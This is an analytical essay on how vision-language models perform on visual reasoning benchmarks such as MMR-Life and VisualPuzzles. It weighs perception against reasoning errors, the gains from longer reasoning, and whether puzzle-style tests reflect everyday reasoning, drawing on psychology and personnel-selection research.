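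The gap between text and pictures also appears outside puzzles. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) reports on models that do tasks in software apps. After practising only on clean text, a model completed 87.5% of the tasks from text and 43.0% from pixels. Training directly on screenshots raised the pixel score only to 55.6%. The tasks were the same in both formats, so at least some of the gap must come from reading the screen.

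### Giving the model longer to reason

More test-time reasoning should raise the score if a model is limited mainly by its reasoning, but should help little if it is limited by perception, since most models encode the image once and can't recover a detail they missed.

When a model scores higher after writing out its working, the original fault was not necessarily in its reasoning, because writing can also help it to see. Chia and colleagues compared direct answers with a prompt that told the model to describe the image and then think step by step. GPT-4V's score on colour puzzles rose from 26.5% to 42.0%, presumably because it had to name each colour before it looked for a pattern. On number puzzles, its score fell from 72.5% to 67.5%.

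On VisualPuzzles, longer reasoning produced inconsistent gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the same with its thinking mode as without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly lower with thinking (42.2%) than without (45.0%), gaining 11 points on analogies but losing almost nine on algorithmic puzzles. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o by 18.5 points on deduction but by only two on induction, where it scored 29.2%, not far above chance. Because o1 and GPT-4o are different models, factors other than longer reasoning may have contributed to these differences.

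Song and colleagues also found that Claude often used the extra text to try another line of thought or check an earlier step. On MMMU, answers with more of this behaviour were more often correct. On VisualPuzzles the behaviour was more common, but they found no significant link with accuracy.

This is hard to reconcile with their error labels. If 56% of Claude's errors came from reasoning, a mode designed to improve reasoning should have fixed some of them. Many of the errors may have started with perception and been mislabeled. Or the thinking mode may have added length without adding anything useful, which is plausible because its answers were nearly identical to the ordinary ones. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

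VisReason's questions require close attention to the picture. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* reports that a step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4o's average score on them by 1.1 points. The gains came mainly from questions that involve combining clues, induction or deduction. Scores on finding the differences between two pictures, counting patterns and 3D reasoning improved little or got worse.

| Type of question | Low | Medium | High |
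|---|---|---|---|
| Combining clues | 45.1% | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| Board games | 30.4% | 36.3% | 42.2% |
| Counting patterns | 15.2% | 32.6% | 37.0% |
| 3D space | 30.8% | 28.5% | 26.9% |
| Sudoku | 15.0% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Spotting differences | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| All ten types | 28.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |

Scores on clue and board-game questions improved with effort, while scores on finding differences between pictures did not, as expected if perception is the bottleneck. But counting scores more than doubled, although counting looks like a perceptual task. Perhaps the model counted more carefully when it listed the items one by one. The counting result is the least certain, because each question is worth 1/46 of the score.

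The drop on Sudoku is stranger, because the puzzle is almost pure deduction. GPT-5-mini had solved ten easy Sudokus in the same format without a mistake, so it knew the rules and could read a simple grid. A single misread digit can ruin a solution however long the model works on it, but that would better explain a score that stayed flat than one that fell. The drop is only slightly larger than chance variation would produce.

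On MMR-Life, Li and colleagues tested models that lack a thinking mode with and without written reasoning steps, and tested thinking models with a minimal, medium or high thinking budget. Longer reasoning clearly improved scores on analogical questions. On inductive questions, written steps lowered the scores of models that lack a thinking mode, and a larger budget did not help thinking models. Li and colleagues suggest that analogy benefits from step-by-step reasoning and induction from quick judgement. This is less convincing because, in their own data, models' scores on the two kinds of question have a correlation of 0.97, which would be surprising if the two required very different ways of thinking.

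Across 14 models, Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of reply length. Because this compares different models, the ones that write more may be better for other reasons. Some open models wrote very long replies and still scored poorly.

Kelly and colleagues report the clearest contrast, in recent models. Their main score estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a question's four close variants four times. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. The mathematical and algorithmic questions make up 29% of the benchmark but account for about 70% of the model's overall gain.

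Some reasoning was still necessary. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% overall with no thinking, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. Raising effort from low to very high added 18 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score but made little difference to Gemini 4 Neon's.

### Where the methods agree, and what the strongest models change

The methods agree most about simple pictures and models from 2024 and early 2025. On ARC-style puzzles, both the labels and the added descriptions point to perception as GPT-4o's most common problem. The hints also point to perception for o1, whose strong reasoning helped little on puzzles about shapes. Longer reasoning also helped little on tasks that depend on comparing pictures closely.

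They also agree that perception doesn't explain every failure. GPT-4V needed the rule as well as the description, and GPT-4o failed about half of the grids that it had perceived correctly. On VisualPuzzles, models were weak at finding the rule behind a pattern, and longer reasoning barely improved this. The evidence conflicts most on that benchmark, because the labels attribute errors to reasoning, yet the extra reasoning didn't help.

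The gap between vision and other skills narrowed quickly in 2026. These are the strict Humanity's First Exam scores for two successive versions of two models, each at the highest effort tested.

| Model | Vision | Spatial | Maths and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.5% | 33.4% | 70.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62.4% | 74.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.9% | 84.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.2% | 90.1% | 98.3% |

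The gap between vision and mathematics fell from 40 points to 21 for Anthropic's Fable and from 19 to eight for OpenAI's model. Part of Fable's improvement is unrelated to perception, because version 5.1 refused to answer more often. Each vision score is based on 51 groups of questions, so the margins of error are wide, about eight points either way for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of all the questions correctly on a single try.

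The 73% share for perception errors therefore applies to a shrinking number of mistakes. It also reflects how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions. They looked for tasks that people find simple and that some model had got wrong, and simple tasks offer few opportunities for reasoning errors. On the harder material in *MMGist*, Yuan and colleagues attributed more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors to reasoning than to perception.

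The 2026 ARC contest showed that models now have much less trouble finding the rule when they are given a puzzle as exact text. So the strongest models can handle difficult inference from a table of numbers and easy questions about a picture. It is harder to tell whether they can do difficult inference from a picture, because none of these studies gave a late-2026 model the same hard puzzles both as pictures and as exact text.

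## Why are both kinds of test said to differ from everyday reasoning?

Li and colleagues built MMR-Life because they thought existing tests left open whether a model could read and solve every puzzle and still fail to follow what is going on in somebody's kitchen. They argue that exam questions and puzzles look unlike daily life and miss the reasoning people do every day, and they infer that a new kind of test is needed to measure it. It is partly true that the tests look unlike daily life, but Li and colleagues offer little evidence that this makes the tests a poor guide to everyday reasoning.

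### The argument behind MMR-Life

Li and colleagues argue that everyday reasoning seldom requires expert knowledge, so a test full of medical scans and chemical structures doesn't reflect it. Puzzles don't require expertise, but their shapes and grids look very different from what people see around them. Most tests of both kinds also show only one picture per question, while people take in one view after another. Someone looking for lost keys, for example, may have to connect the coat in the hall with the bag in the car, and no single photograph would show both. Some tests do use several pictures, such as MMIU and MMRB, which average more than six per question. Li and colleagues object that existing multi-picture tests either include questions that need no reasoning or cover only a few kinds of it.

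They also point out that GPT-5 scored nearly 90% on expert-level tests such as MMMU but under 59% on MMR-Life. This is weak evidence that expert tests differ from everyday reasoning, because people also seem to find MMR-Life harder. The students in its human baseline averaged 72%, while the middle score among MMMU's student volunteers was 83%.

An appendix defines real-life reasoning by two conditions. The problem must come with several natural images, which show real things or realistic simulations of them rather than abstract diagrams. It must also be solvable with common sense and general logic, without complex specialist knowledge.

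Li and colleagues add that they intend the definition only to guide the design of their study, not to apply broadly. This caution is sensible, but it weakens their criticism of other tests. If "real-life reasoning" means whatever satisfies the two conditions, then MMMU and VisualPuzzles fail to measure it only because Li and colleagues chose those conditions for MMR-Life. The criticism matters to others only if the phrase has its ordinary meaning.

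### Expertise, symbols and single pictures in daily life

Whether daily reasoning needs expert knowledge depends on the person. Radiologists read scans and engineers read blueprints every working day. Other people need expert knowledge to understand a rash, a dashboard warning light or a letter from the tax office. They can't work these out alone, which is a good reason to send a picture to an AI model. So the premise that daily reasoning needs no expert knowledge fits what people can do unaided better than it fits what they want help with.

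Common sense is also a kind of knowledge, and it is unclear exactly what it includes. One MMR-Life task asks who wins a hand of Texas Hold 'em poker, which is easy for a regular player and nearly impossible for somebody who has never learned how the hands rank. When Li and colleagues analysed errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they attributed 17% to problems with knowledge.

The claim about pictures is true of puzzles but not of symbols in general. Few people see rows of rotating shapes outside tests and puzzle books, but they do read bus maps, weather charts, road signs and phone screens. MMR-Life itself includes playing cards, simulated collisions, maps of where birds live and frames from *Tom and Jerry* cartoons. Its definition allows realistic simulations, but the cartoons hardly qualify, and Li and colleagues state that they excluded "non-photographic forms". They seem to have used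 a looser and more ordinary idea of everyday life than their definition.

What people see changes continuously, and they decide where to look next, so video would be closer to everyday experience than a set of stills, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They give three reasons for using stills. Video frames are mostly related by their order in time, which leaves little room for questions about analogy or induction. Requiring video would also have ruled out sources such as photographs. Finally, irrelevant frames would have interfered with the measurement of reasoning. Puzzle designers leave out specialist knowledge for much the same reason as this last one, so both groups gave up some realism to isolate the ability they wanted to measure.

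Song and colleagues accept that puzzles may not cover the variety of real situations. They conclude that results may not generalise to specialised fields, while Li and colleagues worry about ordinary life. Song and colleagues suggest adding more questions with several images, or with images that change over time. They defend the basic design by arguing that people without expert training can solve logic puzzles, so it should be possible to measure reasoning separately from expertise.

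STEM tests, puzzles and everyday-scene tests all differ from daily reasoning in ways unrelated to their pictures. Galotti's *Approaches to Studying Formal and Everyday Reasoning* (1989) contrasts the formal problems that psychologists usually set with the ones people meet in their own lives. A formal problem supplies everything the solver needs and usually has one correct answer, and people solve it for its own sake. A multiple-choice question is a formal problem even when it shows an everyday scene. In everyday reasoning, some of the information is missing, several answers may be acceptable, and it is often unclear whether the best answer so far is good enough. Someone looking for lost keys, for example, has to decide which rooms to search and when to give up and call a locksmith.

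### Resembling life and sampling it

Psychologists made similar complaints about their own experiments long before vision-language models existed. In 1976 Ulric Neisser wrote that studies of thinking usually relied on material that was "abstract, discontinuous, and only marginally real". Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) quote this and many similar remarks in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, and argue that most are too vague to be useful.

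*Keep it real* (Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson, 2020) describes a more exact requirement from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked on perception in the first half of the twentieth century. He charged psychology with a double standard, because researchers sample people carefully so that they can generalise to a population, but choose the situations by hand. His remedy, representative design, was to name the range of situations that the result should apply to and then draw a sample from it, as a pollster samples voters.

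Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity" for a different idea, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it comes from. Holleman and colleagues trace how later researchers merged the two ideas, until "ecologically valid" became general praise for experiments that resemble life, often without specifying which part of life. They advise researchers to name the specific context they care about. In an example they take from the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, a laboratory is a poor place to study how children behave at home but a good one to study how they react to a strange room.

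By Brunswik's standard, MMR-Life resembles everyday life but is not a sample of it. Its designers started from images they could collect, many from public datasets on the website Kaggle, and built 21 tasks around seven types of reasoning without surveying how often people face each type. The mix of types affects the score because models are much better at some than others. Spatial questions make up under 10% of the benchmark, and GPT-5 got about 17% of them right, compared with 63% of the rest. If 40% of the questions were spatial, as might suit a delivery robot, GPT-5 would score about 45% instead of 59%. The correct score for "everyday life" therefore depends on whose life is meant and what they do in it.

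### The same logic with cards and with beer

Some of the best evidence that an abstract test can mislead comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual version. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver has to decide which cards must be turned over to check the rule.

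The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule allows anything behind an even number. When Wason first tried the problem on 128 students, five got it right. Almost half chose A and 4, and a third chose only A. Some people resisted the explanation even after they had turned over the 7 and found an A.

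In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers in a bar. The rule was now that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the cards stood for drinkers. A beer drinker replaced the A, and a 16-year-old replaced the 7. The magazine Nautilus reports that 75% of participants solved this version.

A researcher who had used only the letters and numbers would have concluded that hardly anyone can reason about an "if" rule. This supports Li and colleagues, since the score on abstract material greatly understated what people could do in a familiar setting. But an everyday story was not enough. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes an earlier version about postage that had helped British participants who knew that unsealed letters cost less to send. Griggs and Cox did not find this benefit with Americans and concluded that a story helps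 when it connects with the person's own experience. Valiña and Martín, who review the different versions, call this the memory-cueing hypothesis.

If that is right, the bar version is a doubtful measure of reasoning. People may remember what an under-age drinker looks like without inferring anything from the rule, in which case the test also measures knowledge. The two versions also pose slightly different problems, since people check whether a rule is true in the abstract one and look for who is breaking a rule that everybody accepts in the bar one. Memory could also replace reasoning in a test built on photographs. A model might choose the right explanation for a man's glance because it has seen descriptions of many similar scenes, rather than because it connected the frames.

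### Predicting without resembling

A test can be useful without resembling the activity it is about. Reading letters off an optician's chart isn't much like driving, but it shows who should not drive without glasses. Similar reasoning applies to the Chinese civil service exam, the source of some of the puzzles in VisualPuzzles. Officials don't complete rows of figures at work, so the case for these questions must be that people who do well on them also tend to do well at the job.

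Holleman and colleagues describe how doctors who test patients with brain injuries have tried to link their tests to daily life in both ways. Some made the tests look more like cooking or shopping, for example with virtual reality, which doesn't by itself show whether the results predict what patients can do. Others kept the tests and checked whether the results matched what patients could do, as observed by others or reported by the patients.

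Personnel psychologists have the most data on this, because employers want to know which applicants will do well. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of how strongly different selection methods correlate with job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compared these figures with their own revised ones from 2022 in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

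| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample, in which applicants do part of the job | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The revision corrects a statistical error. When an employer hires only high scorers, its staff have similar scores, so the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all the applicants. Researchers raise their estimates to allow for this. But in about 80% of the studies, they had tested people who already had the job and had almost never been hired based on that test. These studies needed little or no correction but had been given a large one.

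Sackett and colleagues now rank general ability tests well below the best methods. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), found a correlation of only 0.22 in studies from this century. Some personnel psychologists think that the new estimates are too low. Results also vary between workplaces, and the spread that Sackett and colleagues report implies a correlation for ability tests of between about 0.13 and 0.49 in most settings.

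Ability tests contain questions much like those in symbolic puzzles, and they forecast performance in jobs they don't resemble, so Li and colleagues can't infer that a puzzle is uninformative from how it looks. But the forecasts are modest, and the methods at the top of the list are all specific to the job. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for sampling the behaviour an employer wants rather than measuring a general trait thought to underlie it. Resemblance to the job doesn't fully explain the ranking, though. The work sample imitates the job most closely, but it predicts only negligibly better than the ability test (0.33 against 0.31), and a written test of job knowledge beats both. This favours STEM tests for anyone who wants to use a model in medicine or engineering.

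Sackett and colleagues point out that job knowledge tests and work samples don't suit applicants who will learn the job after they are hired. Evaluators of general-purpose models face a similar problem, because users will give the models tasks that nobody has listed yet. A general test may then be the only kind available, even if it predicts less well than a specific one would.

### Why findings about people may not hold for models

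Some of the human results carry over to language models. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave new versions of Wason's task to people and to text-only models, mostly from 2022 and 2023. The models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of them.

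But the larger models did better than the people, whose overall accuracy was no better than chance, and made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made this error less often, and more often chose a card the rule did not apply to, such as the K in the usual version. Strong models also improved on the arbitrary rules when a prompt led them to reason step by step. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people and models may reach their answers by different processes, though they found that some of the models' errors depended on how answers were scored.

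Familiarity probably also means something different for a model. Lampinen and colleagues point out that language models have no direct experience of the situations that words describe. A person has handled thousands of cups but seen few automaton diagrams. A vision-language model learns from pictures and text that people chose to publish, which include many textbook figures and worked exam answers but relatively few pictures of unremarkable places, such as the space behind a sofa. Everyday questions may therefore be the unfamiliar kind for a model. That would be a good reason to build tests like MMR-Life, though Li and colleagues emphasise a different one, the resemblance to human life.

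Ability tests predict job performance because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. This link can be weaker in models because they can practice a task far more than a person can. For example, the score of the tiny model trained from scratch for ARC puzzles is no evidence that it could do anything else. A job applicant, by contrast, can hold a conversation and find their way home however long they have studied for the civil service exam.

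Even when models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, the cause may not be a shared ability. Among the models tested on VisualPuzzles, scores on algorithmic and deductive puzzles had a correlation of 0.94. In people, a correlation that high would suggest a shared ability, but Song and colleagues warn that the models may be using the same surface patterns or shortcuts on both. Models are also not independent of one another in the way that job applicants are. About a third of the 37 models tested on MMR-Life belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family or are retrained versions of its members, so a correlation across all of them rests on far fewer than 37 independent cases.

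Psychologists can also usually assume that a participant sees the cards properly. With vision-language models this is often in doubt, and a model that reads clean drawings well may misread a cluttered photograph. Nastase and colleagues give a similar example from face recognition. A network trained on varied photographs can match people at recognising faces, but it would fail badly if trained only on a small set of carefully controlled pictures. They are writing about training, not testing, and they do not reject controlled experiments. But if success with tidy images carries over to messy ones less reliably in models than in people, the look of the pictures matters more for models than research on people would suggest.

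## How do models do on MMR-Life's everyday scenes?

GPT-5 scored 58.69% on MMR-Life in 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.86%, while a group of 12 students averaged 72.28%. Results varied widely by type of question. The two models matched or beat the students on analogies and deductions, but most models did worse than random guessing on spatial questions. These differences come partly from the models' abilities and partly from how the benchmark's makers chose the pictures and wrote the incorrect answer choices.

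### Seven types of reasoning, 21 tasks

Li and colleagues collected 19,108 images from public datasets, websites, videos and older benchmarks, and used them to create 2,646 questions. Every question has at least two images and five options. They divided everyday reasoning into seven types and designed three tasks for each type.

| Type | Questions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 307 | explain a person's action; explain an event in a cartoon; trace a collision to its cause |
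| Analogical | 568 | complete an analogy between animals; choose shoes to suit someone's taste; match a painting to an artist |
| Causal | 263 | predict what follows in a cartoon; predict a collision; predict where a liquid would flow |
| Deductive | 282 | work out how many objects a set of parts can make; find the winner at poker; put recipe steps in order |
| Inductive | 429 | continue a series of bird maps; match a plant disease; continue a series of sports |
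| Spatial | 255 | locate objects in a room; estimate how a camera turned; plan a route |
| Temporal | 542 | put pictures of a crowd in order; choose the next view from a car; find when an action happens |

When the images contained the answer, a program generated the question. For example, frames from a security camera have a known order, so the program can shuffle them and use the original order as the answer key. People wrote questions such as the one about the man who looks to his left after shaving, because someone had to find two events in the scene, one of which explains the other.

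In 45% of the questions the options are pictures, and simple rules determine which wrong pictures are included. For the question about the next view from a car, the wrong pictures come from earlier in the drive or from much later. The other 55% have text options. To write the wrong ones, Li and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B attempt the questions, and people picked the four best wrong answers. Many of the wrong options are therefore mistakes that a model made, which makes them plausible but also especially likely to mislead similar models.

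This process produced about 3,200 questions. Li and colleagues dropped those that three small models all answered correctly, rewrote options whose length or format gave away the answer, and removed questions that were ambiguous or required expertise. In total, they removed about 550 questions. Even if GPT-5 would have answered all of these correctly, keeping them would have raised its score only to about 66%, so the filtering can't account for most of its errors.

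### Putting a crowd in order

One temporal task uses frames from a shopping centre camera. The solver sees several frames in scrambled order and chooses the correct sequence from five options. No frame shows the time, so the solver has to find people who appear in more than one frame, work out which way they are walking, and use their positions to order the frames.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly ordered four frames as 3-1-4-2. It followed a group with a pushchair walking away from the camera, who were closest in frame 3 and progressively further away in frames 1, 4 and 2. A man in a yellow T-shirt walking towards the camera came closer in the same order.

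In an example with five frames, Gemini followed a woman holding the hand of a child in a red coat. It wrote that they were walking away from the camera, but it put the frame in which they were furthest away first. Its answer, 5-3-1-4-2, was the reverse of the correct order. Because the reply contradicts itself, a reader can locate the failure of reasoning without guessing what the model saw. Gemini also wrote that two other sets of people confirmed its order. If the answer key is right, they couldn't have, so Gemini either misread their movements or described them to fit a conclusion it had already reached.

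### Scores by type of reasoning

Li and colleagues tested 37 models with the same instruction to reason before answering. The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 40.21%.

Li and colleagues sampled ten questions from each task, 210 in all, and each of the 12 students answered 50 of them. The paper's main results compare the students' scores on this sample with the models' scores on all 2,646 questions, but an appendix also gives the models' scores on the sample.

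| Type | Students (sample) | GPT-5 (sample) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (sample) | GPT-5 (all) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 79.8% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 53.8% | 54.4% |
| Analogical | 57.7% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Causal | 75.0% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 41.1% | 37.0% |
| Deductive | 70.6% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| Inductive | 63.4% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 78.3% | 73.7% |
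| Spatial | 79.8% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| Temporal | 79.8% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 41.7% | 35.8% |
| Overall | 72.3% | 57.6% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 56.9% |

GPT-5's scores on all the questions were higher than the students' by 21 points on analogy, 15 on induction and 10 on deduction. On the sample, its lead was 9 points on analogy and 3 on each of the others. The sample has only 30 questions of each type, so a model's score has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and the claim that GPT-5 is better than people at everyday induction and deduction is unproven. The students led by 50 points on spatial questions, which is far too much to be chance, and their 30-point lead on temporal questions is probably real too.

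The students lead GPT-5 by about 12 to 16 points, whichever way the scores are averaged. The students' 72.28% counts the seven types equally, whereas each model's total counts every question equally. Weighting the types equally lowers GPT-5's score on the full set to 55.9%, about 16 points behind the students. Weighting the questions equally instead lowers the students' score to 70.9%, about 12 points ahead of GPT-5. On the sample, where the two methods agree for the models, the gap is just under 15 points.

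Some of the sample scores look wrong. GPT-4.1 got 67.4% of all the deductive questions right but only 16.7% of those in the sample, and GPT-4o dropped from 51.4% to 16.7%. Chance or a different mix of tasks is very unlikely to explain drops that large, so the testers may have run or marked the sample differently for these models. The students' abductive, spatial and temporal scores are also identical to two decimal places (79.76%), which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

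The students' mistakes also cast some doubt on the answer keys. The students got 42% of the analogies and 29% of the deductions wrong, on a test that should need only common sense. They may have lost concentration, or some questions may have more than one defensible answer. Each sample question received about three human answers, so Li and colleagues could have checked whether students who missed the same question tended to choose the same "wrong" option, but they don't report this.

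### Why spatial scores fell below chance

On the spatial questions, the models averaged about 15%, and 34 of the 37 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 25.10%, but with only 255 questions, that is barely distinguishable from guessing.

One of these questions shows a bedroom in several pictures. A chair is east of a Hello Kitty toy, and the task is to say where a Minion toy is in relation to a toy pony. Gemini correctly placed the chair to the left of Hello Kitty, and therefore east on the left, but then treated the back wall as north. With east on the left, the viewer is facing south, so the back wall is south. Gemini also correctly placed the Minion nearer the back wall than the pony and further to the left, but because it had the wrong direction for the wall, it answered northeast instead of southeast.

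That is a real mistake about space, and a person who imagined turning around would be unlikely to make it. But a model that guessed at random would score about 20%, and models usually scored less, so something must have drawn them to wrong options. The most likely cause is how Li and colleagues produced those options. Because spatial questions have text options, the wrong answers came from models that had tried the same questions. If a model makes the same mistake as GPT-4o, such as treating the back wall as north, its answer will be among the options.

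The scores loosely fit this explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which helped write the wrong options, scored 11.4% and 12.2%. Only two Gemini models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 20%, and no Google or Anthropic model wrote any options. However, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's small Gemma models also scored below 20%. Wrong answer keys are a less likely cause, since the students got about 80% of the spatial questions in the sample right.

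The spatial scores are good evidence that the models of 2025 could rarely solve these problems, because a model that could work out the room's layout would not have chosen the wrong options. But the scores don't reliably show how far models were behind people, because the wrong options were based on models' mistakes, not students'.

Li and colleagues explain the uneven profile differently. They suggest that models can learn analogy and deduction by associating features or memorising lines of reasoning, but struggle to form more abstract representations of space and time. That may be true, but they did not test it, and differences in the wrong answer options would produce some of the same pattern.

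### What the error analysis found

Li and colleagues labelled the causes of 140 wrong answers from each of the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, taking 20 from each question type. They attributed 32% of the errors to reasoning, 17% to abstraction, 17% to knowledge and 12% to perception. The rest included invented details and misunderstood questions. Among the reasoning errors, 42% were confusions about time, like the reversed crowd sequence. A further 24% mixed up cause and effect, and 24% skipped a necessary step.

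The labelled sample gives each reasoning type equal weight, so these shares don't describe a typical mistake on MMR-Life. Spatial and temporal questions produced about 48% of GPT-5's errors on the full test but 29% of the errors Li and colleagues labelled. Deductive questions produced 5% of its errors on the full test and 14% of the labelled ones. Since causes differ by type, a sample with the same mix of types as the full set of errors would probably have given different shares.

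"Knowledge error" also has an unusual meaning here. The paper prints one labelled mistake for each of the 21 tasks and attributes four of them to knowledge. One is the bedroom question. In another, GPT-5 misjudged how a camera had turned around a toy shark, and in a third it planned a route through a kitchen without allowing for the stove and counter. In the fourth, according to the label, Gemini relied too much on what it knew about geography when it predicted a bird map. The model didn't lack a fact in any of the four. The label covers several different faults, so the 17% isn't good evidence that MMR-Life tests expertise.

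The share of perception errors in the full sample, 12%, may be too low. Seven of the 21 printed examples are perception errors, though the examples were not chosen at random, so the difference may mean little. But several are very clear cases. In one, the solver has to work out how many cylinders are left after building as many toy robots as possible from the parts in two pictures. GPT-5 did the arithmetic correctly but counted three cylinders in the second picture instead of four. As in the bedroom example, the mistake was confined to one identifiable step.

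### How everyday are the questions?

Li and colleagues require natural images, or realistic simulations of them, and questions that people can answer with common sense. Nine of the 21 tasks use pictures that few people would call scenes from daily life: cartoons (two tasks), simulated collisions (two), and simulated liquids, coloured blocks, playing cards, paintings and maps of bird sightings (one each).

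The exceptions are unevenly spread. All three causal tasks use cartoons or simulations, so none of the 263 causal questions shows a photograph. GPT-5's 41% on causal reasoning measures how well it predicts what Tom and Jerry will do next, which balls will collide on a plain grey surface, and where a liquid will run if someone removes a stick. The model might do better or worse on a real scene, such as a child pulling a tablecloth. Two of the three abductive tasks have the same problem.

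The definition allows the collisions and liquids because they follow the physics of real objects. But Li and colleagues criticise puzzles for images that look unlike the real world, and the same criticism applies to coloured cylinders on a grey floor. The cartoons are harder to defend. One question asks why a yellow cat's appearance has changed, and the correct answer is that it swallowed a watermelon and took on the melon's shape. Common sense about cats would rule this out, so a solver needs to know how cartoons work to accept it.

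Some of the other tasks are easier with prior knowledge, though it is hard to measure by how much. The painting task shows several works by one artist and asks for another by the same artist. When GPT-5 solved one of these, it named Degas as the painter and identified the wrong options as works by Modigliani, Magritte, Klee and Delacroix. A student who had never studied art would have had to compare brushwork and colour. GPT-5's advantage on analogies may therefore come partly from knowing art history, which the test was supposed to leave out.

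The plant disease task mostly doesn't require expertise. The solver sees several diseased leaves and picks another with the same symptoms, which is possible without knowing the name of the disease. The poker questions include the ranking of hands from royal flush to high card, so somebody who has never played can usually find the winner. But the list doesn't explain how to break a tie. In one of the printed examples, two players hold the same pair, and the one with the higher side card wins.

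A few questions are carelessly written. In one about a rotating camera, two of the five options both mean "clockwise about 90 degrees". One collision question reads "In the wake of the gray ball comes, what transpires?" In a question about Tom smoking a cigarette, the correct option gives two different explanations separated by a slash, which makes it stand out, although Li and colleagues had revised options to avoid such clues. These errors appear among only 42 worked examples, so the full set probably contains more.

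Li and colleagues accept that many everyday questions have no single correct answer, so they have solvers choose the best of five options instead of writing their own answers.

MMR-Life uses still images instead of video, partly to keep out irrelevant frames, but stills don't show motion. In the tasks that use frames from video, which include all the collision questions, the solver has to infer it. In one question, a green cylinder starts to move after a chain of collisions, and the solver has to choose what set it off. GPT-5 chose a purple ball that reached the scene only after the cylinder had moved. The video would have shown the order of events, which GPT-5 had to infer from a few frames. But the students scored 75% on causal questions and about 80% on temporal ones from the same stills, so the frames usually contained enough information for a person.

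### Have newer models caught up?

All the models in the MMR-Life results date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues still listed GPT-5's 58.69% as the leading result in their slides for ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now. A new run would be harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues published the questions on February 27, 2026, and developers could have trained models on them.

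On MMR-Life's spatial questions, people outscored the best model by about 55 points, but results on other tests suggest that the gap has since narrowed a great deal. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models on 55 benchmarks a year later, in September 2026. On reasoning about three-dimensional scenes and several views of the same scene, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6 and people 94.1, while the other five models scored between 66.8 and 77.2. On two-dimensional spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra matched people, at 96.0 to 95.8.

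The improvement may be smaller for questions about time. The best model scored 75.6 on video understanding, seven points below people, and GPT-6 Astra scored about seven points below people on driving scenes. None of these tests uses MMR-Life's questions or its students, so their scores can't be converted into MMR-Life scores.

Rasheed and colleagues found that the largest remaining gaps were in tasks that require exact measurement or very fine visual detail, such as estimating depth. Of MMR-Life's spatial tasks, the camera questions are the most similar to these, because they require telling a 30-degree turn from a 45-degree one.

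## Which visual tasks that people find easy do models still get wrong?

In 2026, models still had trouble with visual tasks that most people do easily, such as finding the differences between two similar pictures, counting objects in a busy scene, and judging where something is or which way it is heading. It is less clear how often the best models fail at these tasks, because four tests that appeared that year gave very different results. The best model got 55% of the questions right on Humanity's Sixth Sense and 98% on Humanity's First Exam.

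### Finding what two scenes share

*What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) gave an early sign of the problem. Its benchmark, Common-O, has about 10,500 pairs of scenes, and each scene contains three to seven objects such as a plant, a pen and a coffee mug. The model has to pick from a list every object that appears in both scenes. The researchers photographed some of the scenes themselves and made the rest with a video game engine, so that no image could have been in a model's training data.

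Models were good at telling whether a single image contained a given object. On pairs of images, however, the best model, GPT-4o, scored only 35%, and on a harder set with 8 to 16 objects per scene, no model scored more than about 1%. Ross and colleagues conclude that the models could see the objects but could not reason across scenes.

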